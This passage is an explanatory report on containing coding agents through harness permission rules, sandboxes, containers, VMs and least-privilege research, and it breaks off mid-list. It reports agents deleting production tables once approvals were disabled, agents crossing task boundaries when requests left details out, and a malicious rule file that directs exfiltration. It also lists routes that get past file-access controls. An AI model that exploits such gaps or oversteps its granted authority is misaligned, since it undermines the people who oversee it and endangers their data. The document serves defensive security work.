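# Why realistic software environments resist tight agent containment

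## What it means to contain a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files and running commands in a loop. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project for the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Containing such an agent means restricting what it can do, so that a mistake, or an instruction someone has planted in a file it reads, can cause only limited harm.

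Most of the tools for containing a coding agent are older than language models and come from operating systems and server administration. Coding agents are hard to contain because their job consists largely of starting other programs, and those programs rely on a network, logins and live services.

### The agent, the harness and the developer's account

A language model on its own only produces text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop. Another program, the harness, has to carry out those calls. It sends the model the task and a list of available tools, receives a request such as "run the test suite", checks the request against its permission rules, starts the command and returns the output to the model. One request can start a process that starts a hundred others, but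 the harness can usually check only the first command line.

On a laptop, the harness is an ordinary program that the developer launched, so the operating system gives it and every command it starts the rights of the developer's account. Those rights extend beyond the current project to every other project on the disk, the SSH keys in the home directory, saved cloud logins, and whatever the company's internal network accepts from that machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Code as having access to the user's files, shell and network, and says that coding agents are of limited use without that access. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can still read nearly the whole computer by default, including credential files.

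Agents hosted in the cloud inherit a different set of credentials and permissions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) lists keys and tokens in environment variables, access to internal services, and permission to trigger workflows and modify shared databases and configuration. In either setting, the agent gets its access from the machine it runs on, so nobody has to decide that the agent needs it.

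### Authority and its limits

In this report, authority means everything an agent can do, directly or through the programs it starts and the credentials it can use. It is broader than permission. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro explain the difference with a file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file but still not the permission, because Alice acts as his proxy. Software projects contain many such proxies. For example, an agent with no permission to deploy still has the authority to do so if it can push to a branch that a build server deploys automatically.

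A program has some authority merely because of the account or machine it runs on. This is usually called ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where doors open for anyone who is allowed through. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program requests a file by name, presents no credential, and succeeds or fails according to the account it runs under.

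Miller and Shapiro show why a program's file access is hard to restrict, using two commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two names to `cp`, which then has to find and open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any names, `cp` has to be able to open every file the user can open. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat` already open. Current systems still run `cat` with all the user's rights, but for this job it needs only those two files. Compilers, package managers and test runners mostly resemble `cp`, because they take a few names and then find and open the other files they need.

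The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. Their second was that fewer programs would need auditing if someone misused a privilege.

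They paired it with the rule of starting from no access and listing what to permit. They preferred this because a mistake in a list of permissions blocks something, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, which normal use may never reveal.

Miller and Shapiro complain that the 1975 principle of least privilege doesn't make clear whether "privilege" means permission or authority, a difference they consider enormous. For a coding agent, "privilege" has to mean authority, because the agent does so much of its work through other programs.

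Least privilege also sets a minimum. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro stress that least authority must still be adequate for the job, in the right amount and at the right time. Tight containment therefore means giving an agent the authority its task needs and little more. An agent doesn't meet this definition if it cannot run the tests or if it holds the production database password.

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the authority it has. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage grows as agents gain capability and access.

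An agent can have a large blast radius for months without anything going wrong, so a clean history is little evidence of what it could have done. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off command approvals for their agents, on machines whose credentials could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. These were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so the deletions were authorized and no production data was lost. But no control distinguished a scratch table from a critical one. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, anonymized the case and kept the records confidential, so it doesn't show how common this arrangement is.

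### The main boundaries

The harness applies **permission rules** before a tool call runs. In OpenAI's Codex, users can write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands outside the sandbox, based on how the command begins. Claude Code uses the text of the command and, in one mode, the output of a separate classifier model. Permission rules can cover every tool the agent has, including those for editing files and fetching web pages. But it is hard to tell from a command's name what it will do. A rule that allows `npm test`, for example, allows anything in the project's test script. The harness can also stop and ask a person, but this takes up that person's attention.

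**An operating-system sandbox** acts later, while the command is running. It restricts the process and everything the process starts, so the limits hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that checks the destination of each connection. OpenAI's Codex also separates the sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask. Codex leaves network access off by default.

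Containment also depends on which parts of the agent the sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file-editing tools and the helper programs the harness starts for itself run outside the sandbox.

**A container** gives a process its own view of the filesystem and usually its own network settings, while sharing the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. The whole harness can run inside the container, so that its file tools and helpers are contained too. How much a container limits depends on how it is set up. The container checklist in Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code consists of which folders are writable, which credentials are reachable and what the network policy allows.

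**A virtual machine** simulates a complete computer with its own kernel, and the same guide ranks it as the strongest separation. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. In the original design, the only parts of the host visible inside the machine were the folder the user had picked and a configuration folder. The user's credentials stayed outside. This isolation also prevented companies' security-monitoring software from inspecting what the agent was doing. Some add-on tools still had to run on the host because they needed to talk to local processes such as databases.

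**An egress allowlist** lists the outside network destinations that a sandbox permits, and it can be used with any of the enclosures above. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Allowing an agent to reach a domain can permit more than it seems to. Anthropic had to let Claude Cowork contact Anthropic's own servers, because the product cannot work without them, and later learned that this also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. The company now suggests thinking of each allowed domain as a "capability grant", because it opens every function that a program can reach through that domain. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token, so access now depends on a credential as well as the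 domain.

### Where code runs and what its credentials allow

People often treat these two questions as one. The enclosures in the previous section all address the first, by determining which files, processes and network addresses a running program can reach. A credential determines the answer to the second, and it works from anywhere that can reach the service it unlocks. An administrator's key to a cloud account grants the same power inside a virtual machine as on a laptop. If the virtual machine can contact the cloud provider, its isolation protects the laptop but not the account.

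Conversely, an agent running directly on a laptop that holds no passwords or keys could ruin the laptop's files but still have no way into production.

Goel describes a more complicated case. An agent runs in a sandboxed container but may trigger a CI/CD pipeline, the automated service that builds, tests and deploys a project. The pipeline runs elsewhere, with production credentials and permission to change live infrastructure. The agent can write the scripts the pipeline runs, so it can indirectly use credentials that were never in its container. Someone who examined only the container would conclude that the agent could do little damage.

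Good designs confine the agent's code and also limit what that code can do to outside resources such as a repository. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a cloud version of Claude Code that runs each session in an isolated sandbox and keeps the user's real GitHub token outside it. The Git client inside the sandbox holds a narrower credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that it pushes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token.

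### An invoicing application

The needs are easier to count in a concrete project, such as a small company's invoicing application with a Python backend, a JavaScript front end and a PostgreSQL database. The application keeps customers' logos in a cloud storage bucket, which the backend can read but not write to. The company deploys with Terraform, a tool that changes the cloud account to match a written description of its resources.

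The agent's task is to let customers export an invoice as a PDF. This requires a new library to produce the PDFs, a schema change (a change to the database's tables) to record where each PDF is stored, and a new permission for the backend to save files in the bucket.

| Step | What the agent runs | Access the step calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Write the feature | Searches and edits | Read and write access to the project folder |
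| Add the PDF library | A Python package manager | The PyPI package registry; perhaps a second server for fonts and rendering code; write access to the lockfile and the folder of installed libraries |
| Add an export button | The JavaScript package manager and build script | The npm registry; the right to execute the project's build tools |
| Change the schema | A migration script, then the tests | A running PostgreSQL server; a database account that may alter tables |
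| Change the bucket permission | Terraform, first to preview and then to apply | Terraform's plugin registry; its record of existing resources; a cloud credential that can read the account and, to apply the change, modify permissions |
| Try the export | Backend, front end and browser tests | Local network ports; sample invoices; the bucket or a substitute for it |
| Hand over the work | Git | The code-hosting service; a token that may push a branch |

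A package registry is a server that package managers download libraries from, and a lockfile records the exact version of every library a project uses.

Only the first step stays inside the project folder, and the others carry very different risks. Little is lost if the agent wrecks a test database of invented invoices. The credential for applying the bucket change is riskier, because an account that can change permissions can often grant itself more. A careful developer might reserve that last command for a human, but then the agent couldn't check whether the permission change it wrote works.

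### The argument for a built-in conflict

The invoicing task suggests that tight containment and ordinary development may be at odds for structural reasons, beyond any carelessness in how people configure their tools. The argument has four premises:

1. Development work runs the project's own code and tools.
2. That code and those tools need things outside the project.
3. The available controls name paths, domains, accounts and roles, not purposes.
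4. Nobody fully knows the needs before the work begins.

If all four hold, whoever sets the limits must either block some of the work or allow more than the work requires.

The table supports the first two premises for this one project. On the third, the developer wants to allow contact with PyPI to install a PDF library, but the rule they can write names PyPI's address, which covers every package on the server. The developer also wants to allow one new column, but the permission they can grant an account is the right to alter tables. Christodorescu and colleagues relate this to the problem security researchers call the semantic gap. Rules about low-level actions such as clicks and keystrokes are brittle, and rules about high-level intentions may be too vague for the system to enforce.

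Their example for the fourth premise is an agent told to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service. It is easy to state a least-privilege policy that lets the agent reach only that issue and write only in its comment box. But that policy is useless when, a minute later, the user asks for a summary of the issue instead. For the PDF export, even the first policy is uncertain, because the agent may not discover that its chosen library needs extra fonts until the first test fails.

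Claude Code's sandbox illustrates the dilemma. Most database drivers ignore the proxy settings that sandboxed programs depend on, so they cannot connect even to a host on the allowlist. Terraform may fail on macOS because it cannot verify secure connections from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's documented workaround for both is to run the command outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. The invoicing task needs both tools. This is only one sandbox, though, and a container with its own copy of the database would avoid the database problem.

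The argument has several weaknesses. Its conclusion does not say how much unneeded access the agent must have, and unneeded access to a disposable database hardly matters. The second premise is weaker if a team can put what the agent needs inside a sealed sandbox, by preinstalling libraries and copying services.

The third describes present tools more than any law of computing. The `cat` command, for example, receives exactly the two files it needs because naming them also grants access to them. Miller and colleagues reject the idea that safety must come at the expense of function for much the same reason. They want programs to receive authority dynamically, as their work requires it, but warn that doing this through a stream of security dialogs destroys usability. Even with ordinary controls, a team can sometimes make a resource so narrow that naming it effectively names its purpose. For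 example, an account on a database that holds only sample invoices and exists only for testing the PDF export is useful for little else.

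## Why the permissions a task needs are hard to know in advance

The argument's fourth premise is that before a task begins, nobody fully knows which permissions it will need. An administrator can read a conventional program's code to see what it will request. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that least privilege assumes the needed permissions are known, while an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen.

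The permissions an agent needs also change from one task to the next, as when the GitLab user wanted a comment and then a summary. Access that covers every likely request is far too broad for most of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an ordinary access token. In every repository the user can access, the token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. Summarizing a single repository's open issues takes only two of those tools, and neither has to write anything.

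Sometimes the request doesn't specify what the task needs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests of five agent-model combinations on tasks with missing details. The agents mostly guessed instead of failing or stopping, and 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary on what the agent should have done. Hints about how much damage an action could do barely made the agents less willing to act. Anyone who writes a permission list from such a request also has to guess what the task needs.

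### Sufficiency and tightness

A permission list is sufficient if the agent can finish the task with it, and tight if it grants nothing the task doesn't need.

Suppose that the PDF export in the invoicing application needs four permissions, and that a developer guesses four beforehand:

- N = {edit the backend, run the tests, read the invoice template, read the fonts folder}
- G = {edit the backend, run the tests, read the invoice template, read the deployment settings}

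G fails both tests. It omits the fonts the agent needs to produce a correct PDF, and it lets the agent read deployment settings unrelated to the job. A broader rule, such as "read the whole project", would supply the fonts but leave the settings exposed. A stricter rule might block the settings but would still omit the fonts, so the developer has to find out which individual entries are wrong.

Language models make the same two mistakes. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic terminal tasks. Before work starts, a model looks at the instruction and the terminal environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write and execute. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task. Automated checks then determine whether the model's policy lets an agent do the task and whether it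 lets an attack succeed.

Frontier models often omitted permissions the task required while granting access that was sensitive or unused. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) takes this result as evidence that authority does not vary along a single scale from cautious to permissive.

With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of error more consistently. Some settled on broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others on tight policies that broke the task. According to the paper, this happens because a model writing a policy in one go has to find every necessary access and reject every unnecessary one at the same time.

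Its remedy separates the two jobs. The model first simulates the task from start to finish and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether the task supports each entry and how sensitive that entry is. Success on tasks involving sensitive files rose by up to 15.8% among models that had tended to set tight permissions. This is a best case, because those models had the most to gain from a broad first draft. Attacks succeeded less often for every model tested. The improvement still counts against a strong reading of the fourth premise, because some of the missing permissions were predictable and the models had failed to work them out.

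*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gives a small example of a model trained to better predict what access a task needs. A main agent divided work on a land-boundary dispute among subagents. The untrained model gave the image analyst a whole folder of satellite imagery and three tools for reading and searching it, while the trained model gave the analyst two images, one metadata file and the reading tool. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, compared with four for the untrained one. This is a single case, chosen for illustration, and its files already existed under descriptive names such as `legal_boundary_definition.pdf`, which provided more information than a developer has when adding a new library.

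### Why there may be no smallest list

A task can have more than one set of needs, so the single set N in the PDF example is a simplification. Wei and Xiong give the example of an agent that must draft a report from approved records. It can work on the records locally or send them to a hosted analysis service. A permission list can exactly fit the plan that uses the service and still be excessive, because working locally would not disclose the records to anyone.

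Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, shows that the ambiguity can remain even after the agent has settled on a plan. The service's vendor defines the permissions an agent receives, and each one usually covers many operations. Xu counts one grant as smaller than another only if the larger grant allows everything the smaller one does and more. A sufficient grant is minimal if no smaller grant is also sufficient. Two sufficient grants can therefore both be minimal when each allows something the other doesn't.

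Reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, is one such case. Two permissions are minimal for it:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

Someone mainly worried about damage to data would choose the read-only permission, while someone mainly worried about a leak might prefer `bigquery` because it reaches fewer services. Even perfect knowledge of the task would not determine the choice, because it depends on which risk matters more.

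To see how common this is, Xu used Microsoft's and Google's published authorization tables and generated tasks based on how each vendor groups its operations. In Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had no unique smallest grant, depending on the type of authorization. For Google the figure was 3.2%, probably because its permissions are finer. These rates describe only the generated tasks, and nobody knows how often working agents meet such cases. Vendors could remove the ambiguity by offering a permission that covers only the overlap between two competing ones, since the overlap always includes what the task needs.

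### Measuring excess authority

When a task has several minimal grants, a benchmark needs more than a yes-or-no test for excess. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of over-privilege in agents' skills, ranks skills and tools on five levels, from observing to bulk administration, and its tasks are designed to have only one correct minimum each. Real permissions don't fit such a ranking well. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, and it gives a 4 to two permissions that each suffice for the same task, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and the other reaches 11.

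Xu also told six frontier models to choose, from among sufficient grants, the one that added the least authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% they picked one that was clearly worse than another option. The better option was no larger in total operations, operations that change something, services reached or administrative functions, and was smaller in at least one of these. A benchmark that checked only for minimality would give nearly all of these choices full credit.

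Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, weight excess by the harm it could do. Their tool tests defenses, meaning any layer that decides whether an agent's proposed tool call may run. At successive points in a task, it presents the defense with calls the task needs and calls it doesn't, including many that the agent would never have proposed. Sufficiency is then the share of needed calls that the defense allows. The measure of excess, which they call over-privilege leakage, is

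leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of the unneeded calls presented.

A harmless read has a weight of 1, a reversible action that affects someone else has 3, an irreversible action on the user's own things has 9, and an irreversible action that affects other people or money has 27. Suppose a defense for the invoicing agent faces three unneeded calls: two reads of irrelevant files and an email that sends an invoice to a customer. If it allows both reads and blocks the email, its leakage is 2/29, or about 0.07. If it blocks the reads and allows the email, its leakage is 27/29, or about 0.93, even though it allowed fewer calls.

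A defense can eliminate leakage by refusing everything or achieve perfect sufficiency by allowing everything, so neither score is reliable alone. Sharma and colleagues tested five defenses on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an agent-security benchmark. Two of them differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. Equally tight defenses can evidently allow very different amounts of useful work, depending on their design.

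The weights are a matter of judgment, though, and AgentDojo's own checks could confirm only 27% of the labels marking calls as needed or unneeded. The tasks involve banking, messaging, travel and office work, so the scores are weak evidence of how these defenses would handle a build or a database migration.

### Testing a permission by removing it

A more direct way to learn whether a task needs a permission is to remove the permission and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to rule files such as `AGENTS.md`, which describe a project's conventions to coding agents. A malicious or careless rule file can lead an agent to use far more authority than its task requires.

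In their main example, a developer wants a function renamed, and the rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. Their system, Aletheia, works as follows:

1. A language model translates the rule file into separate permissions. Here they are to read the archive, run the copying program and connect to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions, and tests check the renamed function.
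3. Aletheia restores the original project, removes one permission and runs the agent again with the same instructions. It repeats this for each permission, always starting from the full list.
4. If the tests pass both with and without a permission, the task didn't need it, and Aletheia flags the rule file.

Aletheia also has to confirm that each removal reduced access, because taking away permission to read one file has no effect if another permission covers the whole folder.

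The method flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On the harmless files, it took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost about $0.22 per file. But every run used the same model, GPT-5.5, with a limit of eight turns, and the same renaming task, which has simpler needs than most programming tasks. Testing n permissions takes n + 1 runs, so testing 20 for a feature that takes an agent an hour would use 21 hours of agent time, although the runs could go in parallel.

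A run that passes without a permission proves that the agent can manage without it, but a failing run proves much less, because the agent may have chosen a poor plan or run out of turns. Shi and colleagues also warn that an agent may be able to lose any one of several permissions but not all of them. For example, an agent with two editing tools can lose either one and still rename the function, but it cannot lose both. A tester could instead remove permissions cumulatively, keeping each removal that works, but the order would then decide which editing tool remained, because this task also has two minimal lists.

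The largest limitation for the fourth premise is that someone can learn which permissions a task didn't need only after letting the agent do it with full permissions. They also need good tests to tell whether the agent succeeded. This is reasonable for recurring work, such as a weekly library update, but less helpful for a feature the agent will build once.

### Authority that outlasts its purpose

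A permission list can be tight for a whole task and still be too broad at most moments during it. The invoicing agent, for example, may need to alter database tables for only two minutes of a two-hour job. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for temporary access that remains after the agent no longer needs it, and presents PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools, built to remove such access.

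PORTICO depends on a task contract, which someone writes beforehand. The contract lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what is always forbidden. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout option to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

1. **Start.** The agent can use the API file, that file's test and the test runner. It tries to read some packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids them.
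2. **Request.** The agent asks for the serialization file, which the contract lists as available on request.
3. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles for the file. A handle is a token that works only for this task, this file and one kind of access, and it appears among the agent's options at the next step.
4. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. **Revoke.** PORTICO runs the tests, sees them pass and withdraws the handles. If the agent merely states that it has finished, nothing changes.
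6. **Attempted reuse.** The agent tries an old handle, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

The model may still remember what it read. Revocation only prevents further access.

Santos-Grueiro ran 37 small repair tasks five times each with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model much weaker than the best current ones:

| Arrangement | Runs completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
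|---|---|---|
| Fixed narrow list for each task | 21% | 100% |
| The same list plus PORTICO's temporary grants | 87% | 100% |
| One general allowlist for all tasks | 97% | 92% |

The rise from 21% to 87% shows how much a narrow starting list can miss, although many of these tasks were designed to require something outside it. The perfect record for staying within the contract shows only that PORTICO enforces contracts faithfully, because the same contract supplied both PORTICO's rules and the scoring key.

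Another experiment isolated the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with a version that made the same grants but never withdrew them. Both finished the task in all ten runs. Afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse the old access, while the other version allowed all ten. This confirms that revocation works, but it can also prevent a task from being completed. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, which paired contracts with several models, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations and the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended access too early or provided no way to reopen it, and to models that didn't ask for access again.

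All of this assumes that the contract is correct. The agent could not finish its task when Santos-Grueiro deleted the serialization file from the list of possible requests, and PORTICO gave the agent the packaging notes when the contract wrongly included them. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

### Whether granting on demand solves the problem

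PORTICO controls when an agent can access a file, but only for files the contract's author has already allowed. For the PDF export, the author would have to know that the agent would need the fonts folder before anyone had chosen the PDF library. A looser contract could let the agent request anything in the project, but then somebody would have to judge the requests.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a middle course that they have not yet tested. An owner sets an outer limit on the agent's permissions, and within it the agent borrows permissions for short periods by drawing on a budget. A permission uses more of the budget if it is more powerful or if the agent already holds more. The agent can never obtain some combinations, such as private data together with untrusted input and a channel to the outside. An outer limit is easier to write than an exact list because it only has to be wide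 enough, and the budget restricts how much of the extra authority the agent can hold and for how long.

Other systems fall back on asking the user. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives permissions from the wording of the user's task and "blocks" a call that exceeds them by showing the user a permission dialog. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that the wording may be ambiguous, or that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. The same 2026 paper says evaluations should count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. That burden matters because users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Letting another model decide also leads to errors. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its own approval classifier missed 17% of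 52 overeager actions.

Approvers also see each request after the agent has chosen its plan. In the report's example, an agent that had decided on the hosted service would truthfully say that it needed to send the records there. To refuse, the approver would have to know that a local plan existed. Xu recommends showing approvers the alternative grants for this reason, but that helps only with alternatives the system can list, which leaves out most other plans.

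Deciding later does give the approver more evidence. If a PDF test fails because a font is missing, the request for the fonts folder comes with an error message that explains it, and nobody had to predict the need. Small grants also don't necessarily add up to a large one. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of Google operations, taking the narrowest available permission at each step, and in 98.8–99.5% of them the combined permissions were also minimal for the whole sequence.

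So the fourth premise is true of most new work, but it doesn't force anyone to grant broad access at the start. Teams still have to judge requests, and some are much harder to judge than others. A team could automatically approve every request to read a fonts folder, and a wrong approval would do almost no harm. To judge the invoicing agent's request to change permissions in the cloud account, someone has to understand both the change and the plan behind it.

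## Builds run the project's own code with the agent's authority

Most teams let a coding agent run the build and the tests without asking for approval, because it does so many times in a session and has few other ways to check its work. But a build consists largely of programs that the project supplies. The agent can often edit these programs, so permission to run the build also lets it run code it wrote.

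### Build files are programs

Building software means turning source code into something that runs. Many of the files that control this process look like settings but contain code that the build tools execute:

| File | What it contains | When the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| `Makefile` | Shell commands grouped into recipes | When someone builds a target with `make` |
| `package.json` | Named shell commands | When someone runs `npm test` or `npm run build` |
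| `build.rs` | A Rust program | Before the compiler builds a Rust package |
| `conftest.py` | Python code | When the test runner pytest loads the tests |
| `vite.config.js` | JavaScript | When the build tool Vite starts |

A build can run compiler plug-ins, code generators that write source files for the compiler, and libraries' install scripts. When the invoicing agent runs `npm run build`, npm starts a shell, the shell starts Vite, and Vite executes the project's configuration file. All of these steps run under the developer's account, but the harness checks only the first command.

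Making the build files read-only would not solve this, because the agent has to edit `package.json` to add a JavaScript library and is also supposed to write tests, which the test runner executes. Permission to edit a project and run its tests is therefore close to permission to run any code within whatever boundary surrounds the process.

That boundary still helps, because a strange recipe inside an operating-system sandbox can do no more than a strange shell command. The protection disappears for any tool that someone exempts from the sandbox. Anthropic gives the example of Docker Compose, which starts containers described in a project file. If a user exempts it, Claude Code can write that file and then have Docker Compose run it with the user's full access. The same is true of Terraform in the invoicing project, since the agent writes the files that Terraform applies.

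Code that was harmless in the sandbox can also do damage later, when the developer runs the project outside it. To reduce this risk, *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) gives the agent a sandboxed copy of the project and asks a person before changes move to the original. The person can approve all such transfers for an hour, but a change to a build file such as `Makefile` or `package.json` still needs its own approval. The hour-long approval does cover tests and ordinary source files, which the developer will also run.

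### The confused deputy

In these examples, the build had at most the developer's authority. A different problem arises when a program has authority that the person or agent using it lacks.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Hardy's team gave the compiler permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

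The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but it became unsafe when the team gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for a particular file. Programmers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

Hardy's team first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to have the user give the compiler access to the output file itself instead of a name, much as the shell gives `cat` files that are already open. The compiler would hold separate access to the statistics file. A user could then no longer reach the billing file by typing its name.

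The CI/CD pipeline in Goel's example is a modern deputy because it acts on the agent's scripts with production credentials that the agent doesn't have. A compiler inside the agent's own sandbox has no access that the agent lacks, so it becomes a deputy only when the build needs access that the agent must not have.

### A solver with private source files

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, reports a case of this kind from a university research group. Roy uses Claude Code on a flow solver, a program that solves the equations of fluid motion. Such solvers usually combine an open-source base with a group's own models of materials and chemical reactions. Some of those models contain unpublished work, and others come under licenses that let the group publish results but not share the algorithms. The solver won't build without the files for these models, but if the agent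 reads them, their contents go into a transcript that leaves the machine.

Roy therefore wants the compiler, but not the agent, to be able to read the files. "The agent" includes the model, its file tools and every process its shell starts, and "read" means that a file's contents reach the model or the transcript. Roy makes one exception for the output of an ordinary build, where compiler errors may quote a line of a private file because the agent needs those errors to correct its edits.

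Four mechanisms stood between the agent and the files, and only the plain-language instruction file could state this rule. It said what the agent should do but enforced nothing. The other three could enforce rules but had no way to express this one:

- The container controls the user account and the folders visible inside it. The compiler runs in the same container, under the same account, and needs the files to be there.
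- The harness's permission rules match the text of a command or a path. Anthropic says that a rule about a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the same program can be started in other ways. Nor can an allow rule make an exception to a deny rule.
- The sandbox restricts paths for every process the shell starts. Hiding the private files from the agent's commands would also hide them from the compiler.

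The compiler is a child process of the agent's shell, so none of these controls can distinguish its read of the file from the agent's. The compiler opens the file to turn its contents into object code on the same machine, while the agent opens it to put the contents into the model's context.

Other products have the same limitation. Devin's command-line tool hides denied paths from all sandboxed commands for the whole session, so a compiler there would lose the files too. Roy also quotes GitHub as saying that its setting for hiding files from Copilot does not work in agent mode, and Cursor as saying that its ignore file cannot block the agent's terminal.

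Security researchers call Roy's kind of rule purpose-based access control. Roy draws on Byun and Li, who listed three ways for a system to learn the purpose of an access: the requester can state it, each application can be assigned a fixed purpose, or the system can infer it from behavior. The instruction file amounts to having the requester state the purpose. Exempting the build from the rules amounts to assigning it a fixed purpose, which works badly because a build does many different things. Inferring the purpose accurately is hard. Roy's case strongly supports the third premise of the argument for a built-in conflict, that the available controls can specify paths and accounts but not purposes.

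### What the controls covered and cost

Roy listed fifteen routes by which the contents of a private file could reach the agent and worked out which controls would block each one. The container would block none, because the private files sat inside the project folder. The permission rules and the sandbox would both block two routes, the sandbox alone would block seven, and the permission rules alone would block one. In the other five, which no control would block, the agent reads the files through a program that the rules already permit. One of those programs is the compiler, which must be able to read the files to build the solver.

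These counts describe what the controls can express, not how often an agent would get through. Roy saw two of the routes refused on decoy files and did not run the other thirteen, partly because a success on the real files would have disclosed their contents. Roy reached most of the judgments specific to the permission rules and the sandbox by reasoning from documentation and shell behavior. Roy alone chose and classified the routes, so another author might have arrived at different totals. The finding that no control could specify the program doing the reading is more reliable, because it follows from how the controls work.

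The history of one deny list, a list of forbidden combinations of commands and paths, shows how hard such a list is to complete. Over five weeks, Roy revised it four times, always to protect the same two paths:

| Version | Rules | Different commands named |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 |
| First revision | 488 | 128 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 |

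Roy's earlier revisions had added commands, but the fourth added rules to fix an inconsistency. Fifteen commands were forbidden for a protected directory but not for a protected file, because the script that generated the rules kept a separate command list for each. Each rule paired one command with one target, so the rule language had no way to require the same protection for both. Saltzer and Schroeder expected this kind of mistake from lists of prohibitions. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory.

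The list also interrupted other work. In seven weeks of research, the harness refused 64 commands, and 54 of them were chains of several commands on one line. One common chain deleted the old build folder, configured the project and compiled it. A rule against deletion matched the first command, so the harness refused all three.

Agents routinely chain shell commands. Zhao examined 11,070 shell commands from 52 real coding sessions and found that 39% were chains or contained short inline scripts. A rule that allows or blocks only whole lines will therefore often block harmless work along with the part it was meant to stop.

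Roy attributed only four of the 64 refusals to the protected files, although the sorting method may have undercounted these. Another 28 came from rules confining the agent to certain places and 26 from rules against destructive commands. None blocked ordinary work on the protected files. A failure rate can't be calculated from the refusals because Roy did not report how many commands the harness allowed.

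### Type enforcement

According to Roy, a check that could enforce the compiler rule would need four properties:

1. It runs when a program opens a file, because a command may not reveal which files it will open.
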